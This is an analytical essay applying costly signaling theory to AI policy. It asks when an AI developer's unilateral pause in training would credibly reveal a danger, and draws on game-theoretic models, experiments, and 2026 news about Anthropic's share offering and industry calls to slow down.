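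Penalties for lying also affect who should make the decision. With a bias of 0.1 and no penalty, the regulator loses 0.031 on average if it listens to the engineer and then decides, but only 0.010 if it lets him write the rule. If k is 1, it does far better to listen and keep the decision, which cuts its loss to about 0.0002.

Kartik's model connects the two older theories. The sender reveals almost everything when the penalty for lying is extremely large, as in Grossman's and Milgrom's papers, and nothing when the penalty is close to zero and the bias is large, as in cheap talk. The penalty can come from a court, from a dislike of lying, or from credulous listeners, because an engineer with a small bias doesn't want anyone to take a wild exaggeration literally. In an experiment by de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), senders could use free messages, burn money or do both. They preferred free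 messages, and the senders with the most favorable information started burning money only when their interests diverged further from the receivers'. Kartik's model fitted the results best of the models the researchers compared.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

Promises and threats raise a further problem because the sender's interests may change before it is time to act. Susan's promise to work hard in her partnership with Roberto was worthless because she always earned 1 more by slacking. If slacking carried a penalty of 2, Roberto could believe her.

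Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways a government can make its intentions credible. It can *sink costs* by spending money now, for example on mobilizing troops, or *tie its hands* by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word. He focuses mainly on *audience costs*, the punishment voters inflict on a leader who backs down in public.

Suppose a government threatens to defend an island, and a war would cost it 6. A resolute government values the island at 10, so it would fight and gain 4. An irresolute one values it at 3 and would give it up. If the rival believes the threat and backs down, either government keeps the island without fighting. Being believed is therefore worth 6 to the resolute government and 3 to the irresolute one. Only the resolute government would accept an immediate expense between 3 and 6 to be believed, so such an expense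 separates the two, just as an advertising campaign can separate makers of good and bad drinks.

A government can instead tie its hands by vowing never to surrender the island. If voters would punish a retreat so that it left the government 4 worse off, even an irresolute government would fight, since war would leave it only 3 worse off. The rival can therefore believe the threat without knowing whether the government is resolute. The government loses nothing by the vow if the rival stays away, but if the rival attacks anyway, an irresolute government has to fight a war it would otherwise have avoided.

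In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war. They never bluff with either kind of signal, and Fearon acknowledges that the model doesn't explain why real leaders sometimes seem to. The historical evidence for audience costs is also thin. Marc Trachtenberg studied a dozen great-power crises and reported in 2012 that he had found little sign that audience costs were decisive in any of them.

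### Quek's four mechanisms

Quek (2020) points out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that Fearon's two types of costly signal differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether its size depends on what the sender does afterward. Combining these two differences gives four types.

| | The sender pays whatever it does later | The cost depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| The sender pays now | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
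| The sender pays later | Installment costs | Tied hands |

*Installment costs* are future expenses that the sender can't recover. If the United States builds a nuclear base to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Some senders can stop paying, and Quek notes that they may also have to tie their hands to convince anyone that they will continue. A pause in AI development has the same weakness if the developer can resume at any time.

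*Reducible costs* are expenses that the sender pays now but can recover, at least in part, by keeping its word. A government that builds bomb shelters loses the money if there is no war, but the shelters reduce its losses if it does fight. Quek finds examples in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy announced that he had evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. Shortly before Nikita Khrushchev proposed a settlement, Soviet intelligence also reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Both steps reduced the losses America would suffer in a war without improving its chances of winning. We can't tell how much the report about the hospitals influenced Khrushchev, because he learned at about the same time that American forces had gone on higher alert.

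Quek tested the four mechanisms in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults, whom he recruited through an online labor market. They all read that one country had threatened another with war over a piece of territory. Each person saw one mechanism, with a cost chosen at random: 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". They then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6. The average ratings were:

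| Mechanism | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For the first three mechanisms, a low cost was no more convincing than no cost, which fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. Only reducible costs raised the ratings at both the low and high levels. In the abstract of the published article, *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021), Quek concludes that each mechanism can improve credibility when the costs are high. That is too strong for installment costs, where the difference between a cost of 10 and no cost was not statistically significant (p = 0.147).

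Comparing the mechanisms is also risky. The threat was free in all four versions with a cost of 0, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone made more difference than raising the cost from 0 to 10 did for three of the four mechanisms. Participants also had nothing at stake and read a description that stated the country's costs. In an earlier experiment where people played a signaling game for money, Quek found that senders with high resolve were more likely to sink costs, but receivers were equally likely to give in whether or not they saw the signal.

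### Applications to AI policy

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), brought the four categories into AI policy. Its examples include public commitments to test AI models (tied hands), licensing requirements and large investments in testing facilities (sunk costs), long-term monitoring of the chips in data centers (installment costs), and investment in models that are easier to interpret (reducible costs). Its case studies cover military AI, governments' promotion of democratic values in AI, and companies' release of language models, including Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude.

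CSET warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that some signals are costly by accident. A more basic limitation is that the typology classifies costs by when the sender incurs them, not by whether different types of sender have different reasons to incur them. A careful developer and a careless one might both build a large testing facility if it helped them win government contracts.

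In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine which types of state would send a costly signal. They consider how the United States could reassure rivals that feared powerful AI would soon let it dominate them. In their games, State A is about to gain a decisive advantage and is either restrained or aggressive. It sends a signal, and State B then decides whether to attack before A becomes too strong. Each side loses c in a war. If there is no war, an aggressive A can gain V by exploiting its advantage, and B then loses more than c. A restrained A gains nothing by exploiting its advantage.

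Let c be 2 and V be 10, and suppose that B will attack unless it sees a signal. A restrained A would accept a loss of up to 2 to prevent the attack. An aggressive A would accept a loss of up to 12, because peace also lets it exploit its advantage. The aggressive A therefore gains more from being believed than the restrained A does, so no sunk cost can distinguish them. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

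Tied hands can succeed without separating the types. If exploiting the advantage would cost A a penalty of at least 10, even an aggressive A has no reason to do it. Both types accept the penalty, B learns nothing about which one it faces, and B can still safely refrain from attacking. A deposit that A forfeits by exploiting its advantage has the same effect, so reducible costs work too. The conclusions are:

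| Mechanism | Can it separate the types? | Can it keep an aggressive A from exploiting its advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | No | No |
| Installment costs | No | No |
| Tied hands | Only in a special case | Yes, if the penalty is at least V |
| Reducible costs | Only in a special case | Yes, if the deposit is at least V |

In the special case, an aggressive A would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused. With tied hands and the numbers above, the types separate if leaving the advantage unused would reduce an aggressive A's payoff by at least 2 and the penalty for exploiting it is at least 12. But an aggressive A then reveals its type by refusing to signal, which causes the war that the signal could have prevented.

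A large enough penalty may be hard to find. Patell and Guest note that voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a rival, and that a dominant country would have little to fear from foreign opinion. A country that AI had made much richer might also not mind losing its deposit. They suggest depositing things that AI couldn't make more abundant, such as historical artifacts.

They also consider making exploitation impossible, for example by building AI systems that lack the necessary capabilities. B would then need proof that A's known systems lack those capabilities and that A has no secret systems. Like the maker of a safe heater, A would have to prove that something doesn't exist.

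The games assume that A is certain to gain its advantage. Patell and Guest think reassurance is easier when B doubts this, since a signal then only has to bring the risk below the level at which B would attack. If being dominated would lower B's payoff by 20, B prefers peace as long as the probability of being dominated is below 2/20, or 10%.

Their last game applies the same threshold to the chance that a restrained government later turns aggressive. They conclude that tied hands can fail if this chance exceeds 10%. But in their model, a penalty of at least V already deters an aggressive government, so a change of government matters only if the new leaders value dominance more than avoiding the old penalty.

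### Promises that the sender can revise

A penalty for breaking a promise is also useless if the sender can change the promise first. Suppose a manufacturer promises to withdraw its heater if tests reveal a certain fault. Withdrawing it would cost $5 million, and breaking the promise would cost $6 million in lost customers, so the promise looks credible. But if the manufacturer can rewrite the promise before the results come out, at a cost of only $1 million in lost trust, it will do so whenever it expects the tests to find the fault. Raising the penalty for a breach to $60 million would not change that. An AI developer's commitment to pause under certain conditions has the same weakness if the developer alone can change the conditions.

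Patell and Guest suggest using institutional procedures to make it harder to remove some commitments, such as a rule in an AI system's specification requiring the system to respect other countries' sovereignty. The sender could also give an outsider control over the penalty. They cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which any participant could report a serious violation to the United Nations Security Council. Sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Patell and Guest are unsure whether an automatic penalty for misusing AI should include a similar way to stop it. A dominant state might use it to escape punishment, but without it, nobody could stop a disastrous penalty set off by a false alarm.

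## When a development pause would separate dangerous from safe

A pause by an AI developer would reveal more about the dangers of AI than any warning only if what the developer loses and gains by pausing depends on whether it knows of a danger. Some people think a pause would be more revealing because a developer can rewrite a promise to pause, but starts to incur losses once it stops training new models.

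### Warnings and the direction of bias

A public warning is easy to issue, so its value as evidence depends on the developer's bias. Some developers may gain from alarm, perhaps because investors assume a dangerous model is a powerful one. Suppose such a developer warns 90% of the time if it knows of a danger and 60% of the time if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a warning raises the estimated probability of danger from 10% to only 14%. Other developers lose from alarm because it frightens customers and attracts regulators. If such a developer warns 30% of the time when it knows of a danger and 5% of the time when it doesn't, the ratio is 6, and a warning raises the estimate from 10% to 40%.

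The law requires companies to disclose risks to investors. A company that leaves one out may face lawsuits from shareholders, while listing one that never materializes does it little harm. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, on October 26. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages list risks, among them "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A developer that knew of no particular danger would probably have included much the same warning, so the warning is weak evidence of danger.

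Anthropic also told investors that a serious incident involving any company's AI could bring "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses" that would harm its business. If public alarm hurts Anthropic, a warning it gives voluntarily would be more convincing than one it must include in a prospectus.

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that a developer's statements of ethical commitment signal ethical intent only if developers that make them reliably behave better than those that don't. Rosenstock adds that signals that require enough sacrifice to be convincing might be incompatible with competitive success.

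### The argument for a pause

*Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History* (2026), a short story posted on the forum LessWrong in April and labelled as fiction, is one of the fullest statements of the argument. It imagines that Anthropic stops training new models because its safety techniques aren't adequate for them. Claude stays on sale, and the company gives no date for resuming. Trading in its shares freezes, and analysts put its losses at $150 billion to $250 billion. Before the pause, people could dismiss developers' safety work as "safety-washing", a show for employees, regulators and the public. An analyst in the story says this is harder to believe of a company that has just lost $200 billion. The narrator concludes that nobody can reasonably dismiss the worry about AI without explaining why Anthropic made such a costly decision.

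Other advocates of a unilateral pause suggest a shorter one, of perhaps three months, in which the developer would put all its resources into safety research and let outsiders verify this. The reasoning is the same in both cases:

1. Pausing development costs the developer a great deal.
2. A developer that saw no danger would not pay that cost.
3. Observers know both of these things.
4. A pause therefore reveals that the developer has seen a danger.

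The first premise is plausible, but the second doesn't follow from it. Accepting a large cost shows only that the developer expected something worth at least as much in return, which might not be safety.

Readers of the story questioned the third premise. The imaginary Anthropic publishes no evidence, and one commenter wrote that a company has failed if its pause leaves people asking why. Another said he would have thought the company irrational. People can't infer much from a pause if they can't tell what the developer gave up or hoped to gain by it.

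### A model of the pause

Four amounts determine whether a pause is informative. A developer that pauses gives up R. If observers conclude that there is a danger, their response is worth G<sub>d</sub> to a developer that knows of one and G<sub>s</sub> to a developer that doesn't. A developer that knows of a danger also avoids a private loss, L, by pausing, whether or not observers conclude that the danger exists.

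Suppose observers take a pause as proof of danger. A developer that knows of a danger then gains L + G<sub>d</sub> − R by pausing, and one that knows of none gains G<sub>s</sub> − R. They behave differently, in the way the argument requires, only if

L + G<sub>d</sub> ≥ R and G<sub>s</sub> < R

This is the condition for separation through unequal gains, as in Nelson's theory of advertising, with the private loss added. The table shows three cases in billions of dollars, all with R at 5.

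| L | G<sub>d</sub> | G<sub>s</sub> | Net gain from pausing if it knows of a danger | Net gain from pausing if it knows of none | Who pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | +2 | −3 | Only the developer that knows of a danger |
| 1 | 6 | 8 | +2 | +3 | Both |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −3 | Neither |

A developer gives up the same amount by pausing in every row, but a pause proves danger only in the top row. In that row, continuing to train also shows that the developer knows of no danger.

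Those payoffs also allow an equilibrium in which observers ignore pauses and nobody makes one. Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion rules it out, because only a developer that knew of a danger could gain from a pause that cost $5 billion.

If G<sub>s</sub> is 8, both developers would pause as long as pausing convinced observers. But then the observers' belief that a pausing developer knows of a danger would stay at the prior, say 10%. If a belief of 10% is worth a tenth as much to a developer as certainty, neither would pay $5 billion for it, so both would stop pausing. A more expensive pause wouldn't help, because the developer that knows of a danger would pay at most $7 billion to be believed, while the other would pay up to $8 billion.

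In the bottom row, a developer that knows of a danger keeps training because stopping would leave it $2 billion worse off, so its decision to continue is not evidence that its models are safe. Rosenstock worries about this situation, in which a signal costs more than even a sincere developer can justify.

A developer also chooses how long to pause. Suppose a pause costs $500 million a month, and the other amounts stay as they are in the top row however long it lasts. To be believed, a developer that knew of no danger would be willing to pause for up to four months, and one that knew of a danger for up to 14. Observers should therefore withhold judgment until a pause has lasted longer than four months, or until the developer has bound itself to continue that long. If they were convinced on the first day, a developer that knew of no danger could pause for a week, collect its $2 billion gain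 and resume.

### When the harm falls on other people

Suppose a dangerous model would harm the public but not its developer, and the developer cares only about profit, so L is zero. Suppose also that regulators, investors and rivals respond to a pause the same way whether or not the danger is real, so G<sub>d</sub> and G<sub>s</sub> are equal. A developer that knows of a danger then has the same payoffs as one that doesn't, so both make the same choice, and no sacrifice, however large, separates them. For example, neither will give up $5 billion to be believed if being believed is worth $4 billion, and both will give up $200 billion if it is worth $250 billion.

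An exception arises if the truth comes out later. Customers and officials might then reward a developer whose warning proved correct and stop trusting one that had raised a false alarm, which would make G<sub>d</sub> larger than G<sub>s</sub>. But it is hard to establish whether the danger was real if the developer never builds the dangerous model.

Otherwise, a pause is credible only if the developer would bear some of the harm or cares about the people who would. In the model, caring has the same effect as a private loss. Suppose being believed is worth $2 billion to either type of developer and a pause costs $5 billion. A developer that knows of a danger will then pause only if preventing harm to others is worth at least $3 billion to it. If its pause would avert an expected $300 billion of harm, it only has to value each dollar of harm to others at one cent. But if rivals would cause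 nine tenths of that harm anyway, it has to value each dollar at ten cents.

Observers usually don't know how much a developer cares about harm, so how strongly a pause suggests danger depends on their estimate. Suppose that 4% of developers would gain enough from a pause to make one whether or not they saw a danger, and another 36% would pause only if they knew of a danger, because they care about the harm. A pause is then ten times as likely if there is a danger (40% compared with 4%), so an observer who thought the chance of danger was 10% should raise it to 53% after seeing one. If the second group were only 4% of developers, a pause would be twice as likely if there were a danger, and the observer's estimate should rise to 18%. If the second group were empty, it should stay at 10%. A pause is therefore evidence of danger only to observers who already think the developer might care about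 the harm.

The developer's own statements are poor evidence that it cares about danger. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of "Company Purpose", Anthropic's term for its aim of benefiting humanity, in the company's prospectus, but a developer that didn't care could print the phrase just as easily. The distribution of votes is more useful, because it determines whose concerns matter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, explains that the founders will jointly control a share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Founders who cared about a danger could therefore overrule outside investors who wanted to keep training, but having the votes doesn't show that they would. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive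 a missed revenue target.

### Pausing for self-protection

Some dangers threaten the developer itself. Suppose a developer is worth $1.5 trillion, and continuing development creates a 1% chance of a disaster that would wipe it out. The expected loss is $15 billion, three times the cost of the pause in the examples. If pausing removed this risk, even a developer that cared only about profit would pause, whether or not anyone was watching.

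The company's value limits this motive. If the disaster did $10 trillion of damage, the owners could lose no more than their $1.5 trillion. Insurance might not cover the rest. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Much of the harm would then fall on people with no say in whether the developer pauses.

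Observers can learn as much from a pause made for self-protection as from one meant to inform them, and possibly more. If a developer pauses in secret and the news leaks unexpectedly, it didn't pause in order to be believed, so a developer that saw no danger would have had no reason to pause. Rosenstock notes that companies can't choose which of their visible actions other people treat as evidence. Once developers expect leaks, however, they can use a secret pause as an announcement.

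Observers can also estimate how large a danger the developer had in mind. A developer that pauses must expect L to be at least R − G<sub>d</sub>. If a pause costs $5 billion and being believed is worth $2 billion, a developer that pauses must expect to lose at least $3 billion by carrying on. Observers can't tell from this figure what kind of loss the developer feared, because a wave of lawsuits and a threat to human life could produce the same number.

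A pause that leaves existing products on sale implies more concern about future models than about current ones. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the risk of having a model in use from the risk of moving to a stronger one. A development pause removes only the risk of moving to a stronger model, and only while it lasts.

### What a pause would cost in late 2026

A developer that stops training doesn't lose its current revenue, because its existing products stay on sale. At first it may earn more, since the chips it used for training can serve customers. In Gan's main scenario, a developer normally devotes 50% of its computing power to improving its models, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. If all of it went to serving customers, Gan's formula implies that the monthly value of the service to them would be about 49% higher, as long as the models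 stayed the same.

The losses would come later, as rivals released better models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A six-month pause might cost it a smaller share than that, since many customers might keep using the older models if Anthropic offered nothing newer. But customers move to new models quickly, and none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead for long. Gan cites an estimate that if the leading country stopped, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up, but competing American companies are much closer together.

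Published revenue figures give a rough idea of the money at stake, but companies count revenue differently. In September 2026, news outlets put OpenAI's annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, at about $70 billion. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected this to $50 billion. The higher figure came from an attempt to count OpenAI's sales the way Anthropic counts its own. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* compares OpenAI's $50 billion with Anthropic's $65 billion at the end of July, but the two figures use different methods. By Anthropic's method, OpenAI's September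 figure would be higher than Anthropic's July figure.

The provider's cut isn't part of R, because the developer never keeps it. Most of the remaining revenue would be a real loss, because many of the developer's costs are fixed. Anthropic has agreed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft $252 billion for computing over several years "regardless of actual usage", according to figures that thezvi quotes. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it pauses, so the payments aren't a cost of pausing, but they mean that it saves little when it loses a customer. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that slower growth could therefore leave it short of cash. The danger isn't immediate, because Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

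Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $67 billion at an annual rate. The R of $5 billion in the examples is about 7% of that annual figure. A pause of a few months might cost this much if it drove away a small share of customers for a year. A pause long enough for rivals to move well ahead could cost many times more.

The effect on the company's valuation could be larger still. In October, estimates of Anthropic's value ahead of its share sale mostly ran from $1 trillion to $2 trillion, although one research firm put it at $150 billion. A 10% fall from $1.5 trillion would be $150 billion. This fall shouldn't be added to the lost sales, since the valuation already reflects the profits investors expect from future sales. Some of it might also be a response to news of a danger, which investors could have learned about without a pause.

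The fall would depend on how investors interpreted the pause. If they expected it to end soon, or took it as a sign that the company had built something powerful, the price might barely move. A developer therefore can't know R exactly when it decides to pause, and observers can't simply infer it from the share price afterward. The LessWrong story assumes that resuming a week later wouldn't undo the damage, which makes almost the whole loss a sunk cost. Other companies in the story also lose more than $800 billion in value, but those losses wouldn't make the pause more credible, because the developer doesn't bear them.

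### Whether rivals would slow down

How rivals respond affects a pause's credibility as well as its usefulness. The $1.5 trillion company in the earlier example has an expected loss of $15 billion. If rivals would cause the same disaster four times out of five anyway, pausing alone saves the company only $3 billion, which is less than an R of $5 billion. If being believed made the rivals stop too, the company would also save the other $12 billion. A developer that saw no danger would have no such loss to avoid. The prospect of a joint slowdown can therefore make G<sub>d</sub> larger than G<sub>s</sub> even for developers that care only about profit, but not if rivals would carry on regardless.

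In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. Each firm chooses how fast to improve its models, from zero (a pause) to one (a race), and can change its speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, between zero and one. Whenever the better firm's models are ahead of safety research, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. In the simplest version, this risk is a constant λ per unit of time. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own models improve and shrinks at a lower rate, β, as its rival's models improve.

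A leader that slows from full speed to g while its rival catches up avoids the risk for a time but gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth. If both firms slow down, each gives up only (1 − g)(α − β), because it no longer suffers from its rival's faster progress. These two amounts are the model's cutoffs for the risk. When the risk is below the lower cutoff, firms can't sustain a joint slowdown. Between the two, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both equilibria. Above the higher cutoff, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

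Suppose α is 2, β is 1, g is one half, and firms discount future profits at a rate, r, of 3 per unit of time. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1. When two firms start level with safety research, each firm's payoff per unit of current profit is 1/(r − α + β + λ) if both race and 1/(r − g(α − β)) if both keep pace with safety.

| Risk λ | Payoff if both race | Payoff if both keep pace with safety | Equilibrium |
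|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Either |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Keeping pace with safety |

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the risk from the start, so a pause reveals nothing in their model. But the table suggests what might happen if a pause changed a rival's mind. A rival that raised its estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 0.3 would still race. If the pause convinced it that the risk was 0.9, a joint slowdown would become possible, but each firm might keep racing because it expected the other to, like Farrell and Rabin's hunters who settle for rabbits. Only a rival convinced that the risk was above 1 would have a reason to slow down even if it expected the other firm to race.

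In one numerical example, the leader is slightly ahead of its rival, safety research has fully caught up with the leader, and the risk is 0.9. If the leader slows down and the rival races on after catching up, the leader ends up with 0.340 per unit of current profit, compared with 0.345 if it had raced from the start. If the rival slows down too, the same formulas give the leader 0.370. The leader therefore gains on average by slowing down first if it thinks the chance that its rival will follow is above about 17%. This is encouraging for advocates of a unilateral pause, but the example assumes that safety research has already caught up. If safety research is far behind, the leader in the model races on, because waiting would take too long and its existing AI systems would remain dangerous in the meantime.

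These firms slow down only to protect their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about harm to society would slow down more readily. By the same reasoning, firms would slow down less readily if a disaster could harm the public without putting them out of business. If only one disaster in three would end their profits, they would treat a risk of 0.9 like a risk of 0.3 and race. A rival could therefore fully believe a warning and still have no financial reason to act on it.

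Secrecy makes a joint slowdown harder to sustain, because a firm that hides its progress can build up a lead before its rival reacts. With a risk of 0.9 and the other numbers above, cooperation lasts only if each firm can observe the other's progress within about 0.6 units of time. Fudenberg and Koh haven't matched these units to months, so we can't infer how much delay real companies could tolerate. They suggest shortening the delay by placing outside evaluators inside the companies. During a unilateral pause, evaluators could also confirm that the developer had stopped training, which neither rivals nor the public can see for themselves.

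## Other reasons a developer might pause

Outside evaluators can confirm that a developer has stopped training, but they can't see why it stopped. It may have found a danger, or it may be short of chips or about to sell shares.

Suppose observers put the chance of danger at 20%. A developer that sees a danger pauses because of it half the time. Whether or not there is a danger, there is also a probability m that the developer has a private reason that is enough to make it pause. A developer that sees a danger then pauses with probability 0.5 + 0.5m, and one that sees none pauses with probability m.

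| Chance of a private reason, m | Pauses with a danger, per 1,000 developers | Pauses without one | Belief in danger after a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 105 | 40 | 72% |
| 0.4 | 140 | 320 | 30% |
| 1 | 200 | 800 | 20% |

Even if each private reason is unlikely, m can be large. For example, five independent reasons with a 10% chance each give an m of 41%.

In the bottom row, every developer would have paused anyway, so a pause leaves the belief at 20%. If critics prove that a developer had a selfish reason that was enough to make it pause, the pause no longer counts as evidence, but this doesn't show that the developer's models are safe.

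### Two hidden traits and one visible action

Developers in this example differ in what they know and in what else they gain by pausing, and observers can't see either. Frankel and Kartik (2019) study senders like these in *Muddled Information*. Each sender has a *natural action*, the one it would take if nobody drew conclusions from it, and a *gaming ability*, which determines how easily it can go beyond that action. Observers who see a long pause can't tell whether the developer sees a great danger or can easily prolong a pause.

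In Spence's model, a bigger raise for educated workers doesn't make education less informative, because productive workers can get more education until the others stop matching them. Frankel and Kartik find that when people differ in two hidden traits, higher stakes make their actions reveal more about their ability to game the signal and less about what they would have done without those stakes.

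They use a simpler version of the model in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), and it shows why. Let n be the number of months a developer would pause if nobody were watching, which depends on the danger it sees, and let g be its gaming ability. Prolonging the pause by e months for show costs it e²/(2g). For each month of pause, observers raise their estimate of n by β, and each unit of that estimate is worth s to the developer. The developer prolongs the pause until another month would cost more than it brings in, which gives a total length of

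x = n + sβg

Observers can subtract the average exaggeration, but they can't correct for differences between developers. If n and g are unrelated and both follow a bell curve with a variance of one, the best β for observers is the share of the variation in x that comes from n:

β = 1/(1 + s²β²)

β is 0.8 when the stakes are 0.625, 0.5 when they are 2, and 0.2 when they are 10. β is also the share of the uncertainty about n that the pause removes, so the pause removes 80% of it at the lowest of these stakes but only 20% at the highest.

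Observers judge more accurately if they can commit in advance to a weaker reaction, because developers then exaggerate less. With stakes of 2, observers' average squared error is smallest when β is about 0.42 instead of 0.5. A regulator might announce that it will respond to any pause with an inspection and nothing more. It would have to bind itself, because once developers exaggerated less, their pauses would be informative enough to justify a stronger reaction.

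Raising the stakes of a test can make its scores more informative. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar Brazilian students who took the same test, either as a low-stakes assessment of their school or as an entrance exam for the country's top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider on the entrance exam, which suggests that richer students prepared for it. But the entrance exam scores were better at predicting how students did at college, possibly because students who prepare well for an exam also do well at college. Gaming does less harm to a signal when it is related to what observers want to know, and the same is true of a developer's private reasons for pausing.

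### Good deeds done for show

In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, Bénabou and Tirole (2006) apply similar reasoning to good deeds such as giving blood. People may do them because they care, get something in return or want to look good. Observers see only the deed, which depends on the sum of the three motives.

A reward for a good deed makes the deed weaker evidence that the person cares. Suppose that people vary as much in their desire for money as in how much they care, and that the two are unrelated. If the reward has size y, the weight observers should give the deed as evidence of caring is 1/(1 + y²). This weight is 1 without a reward, 0.5 with a reward of 1 and 0.2 with a reward of 2. Some people who do good deeds partly to look good may therefore stop, so a reward can reduce the number of good deeds.

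Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson with 238 potential blood donors. Without payment, 52% of women agreed to join a donor program. With an offer of about $7, only 30% did, and when women could give the money to a cancer charity, 53% did. Men's rates changed much less (28%, 37% and 33%). The theory explains this difference if women cared more than men about appearing compassionate, but the experiment did not establish that they did.

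Publicity has a similar drawback. It encourages good deeds but makes people suspect the donor wanted attention. When people differ in how much they care about their image and publicity is already high, eight times as much publicity only doubles the average incentive to look good, because each deed then provides only a quarter as much evidence that the donor cares about the cause.

A famous pause could be less convincing than an obscure one for the same reason. Suppose public attention raised the chance that a developer that saw a danger would pause because of that danger from 50% to 90%, but also raised m from 0.05 to 0.4. Belief in danger after a pause would then be 37% instead of 72%.

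### Advertising a powerful product

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the American housing crash of 2008, replied on X the next day. Vanguardia's *Crisis de gigantes en IA es ‘pura exageración y palabrería’* (2026) reports his argument that language models aren't AI and won't become general AI, so there is nothing to slow down. He added that a slowdown would protect established companies from fast-moving competitors and give companies an excuse for growth that was already weakening, and that talk of danger creates the hype that share offerings need.

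Burry's claim about hype concerns G<sub>s</sub>, what a developer that sees no danger gains if people believe there is one. A developer with only this motive would choose the cheapest gesture that worked. An essay or an interview costs far less than a halt in training, and Burry was responding mainly to words. If words weren't enough, the developer would pause briefly, as publicly as possible, and emphasize what its models could do. Experts interviewed for BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (2026) suspected that OpenAI's later pause was also partly for publicity.

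The usual reply is that the warnings predate the motive. Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S* points out that Anthropic has talked about catastrophic risks for years. The company is therefore unlikely to have invented its concern for a share sale in 2026, although it was already raising money from investors when it gave the earlier warnings. A long record of warnings also makes it more plausible that the company would pause over a danger, but it makes each new warning less informative, because a company that warns every year would have warned this year whether or not it had found anything new.

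Another reply is that alarm is bad for business. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that talk of slowing down unsettled some of the companies' customers. This is a real cost, but it doesn't rule out the marketing motive, because a 1% rise in a valuation of $1.5 trillion is worth $15 billion, far more than a few startups are likely to spend.

### Slowing rivals and shaping the rules

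A company can also profit from alarm if it leads to rules that hold back competitors. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can gain even from a rule that is expensive to follow. For example, if a licensing rule costs a leading developer $2 billion a year but drives out a cheaper competitor that was reducing the developer's annual profits by $5 billion, the developer gains $3 billion a year.

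Burry argues that Chinese and open-source developers are eroding the American leaders' advantage. After Amodei asked for a legal waiver so that AI companies could discuss a slowdown without breaking antitrust law, Alvaro Bedoya, a former Federal Trade Commission official, objected to letting large companies coordinate in ways that keep cheaper competitors out.

A developer that only wanted to hold back its rivals would ask for a joint slowdown and refuse to pause alone, because pausing alone would give them time to catch up. A developer that sincerely feared a disaster would also prefer a joint slowdown if its rivals were likely to cause the disaster anyway. This weakens the argument made by David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief AI adviser, who said, according to the Hindustan Times, that if Anthropic and OpenAI thought a slowdown was important, they should go ahead on their own.

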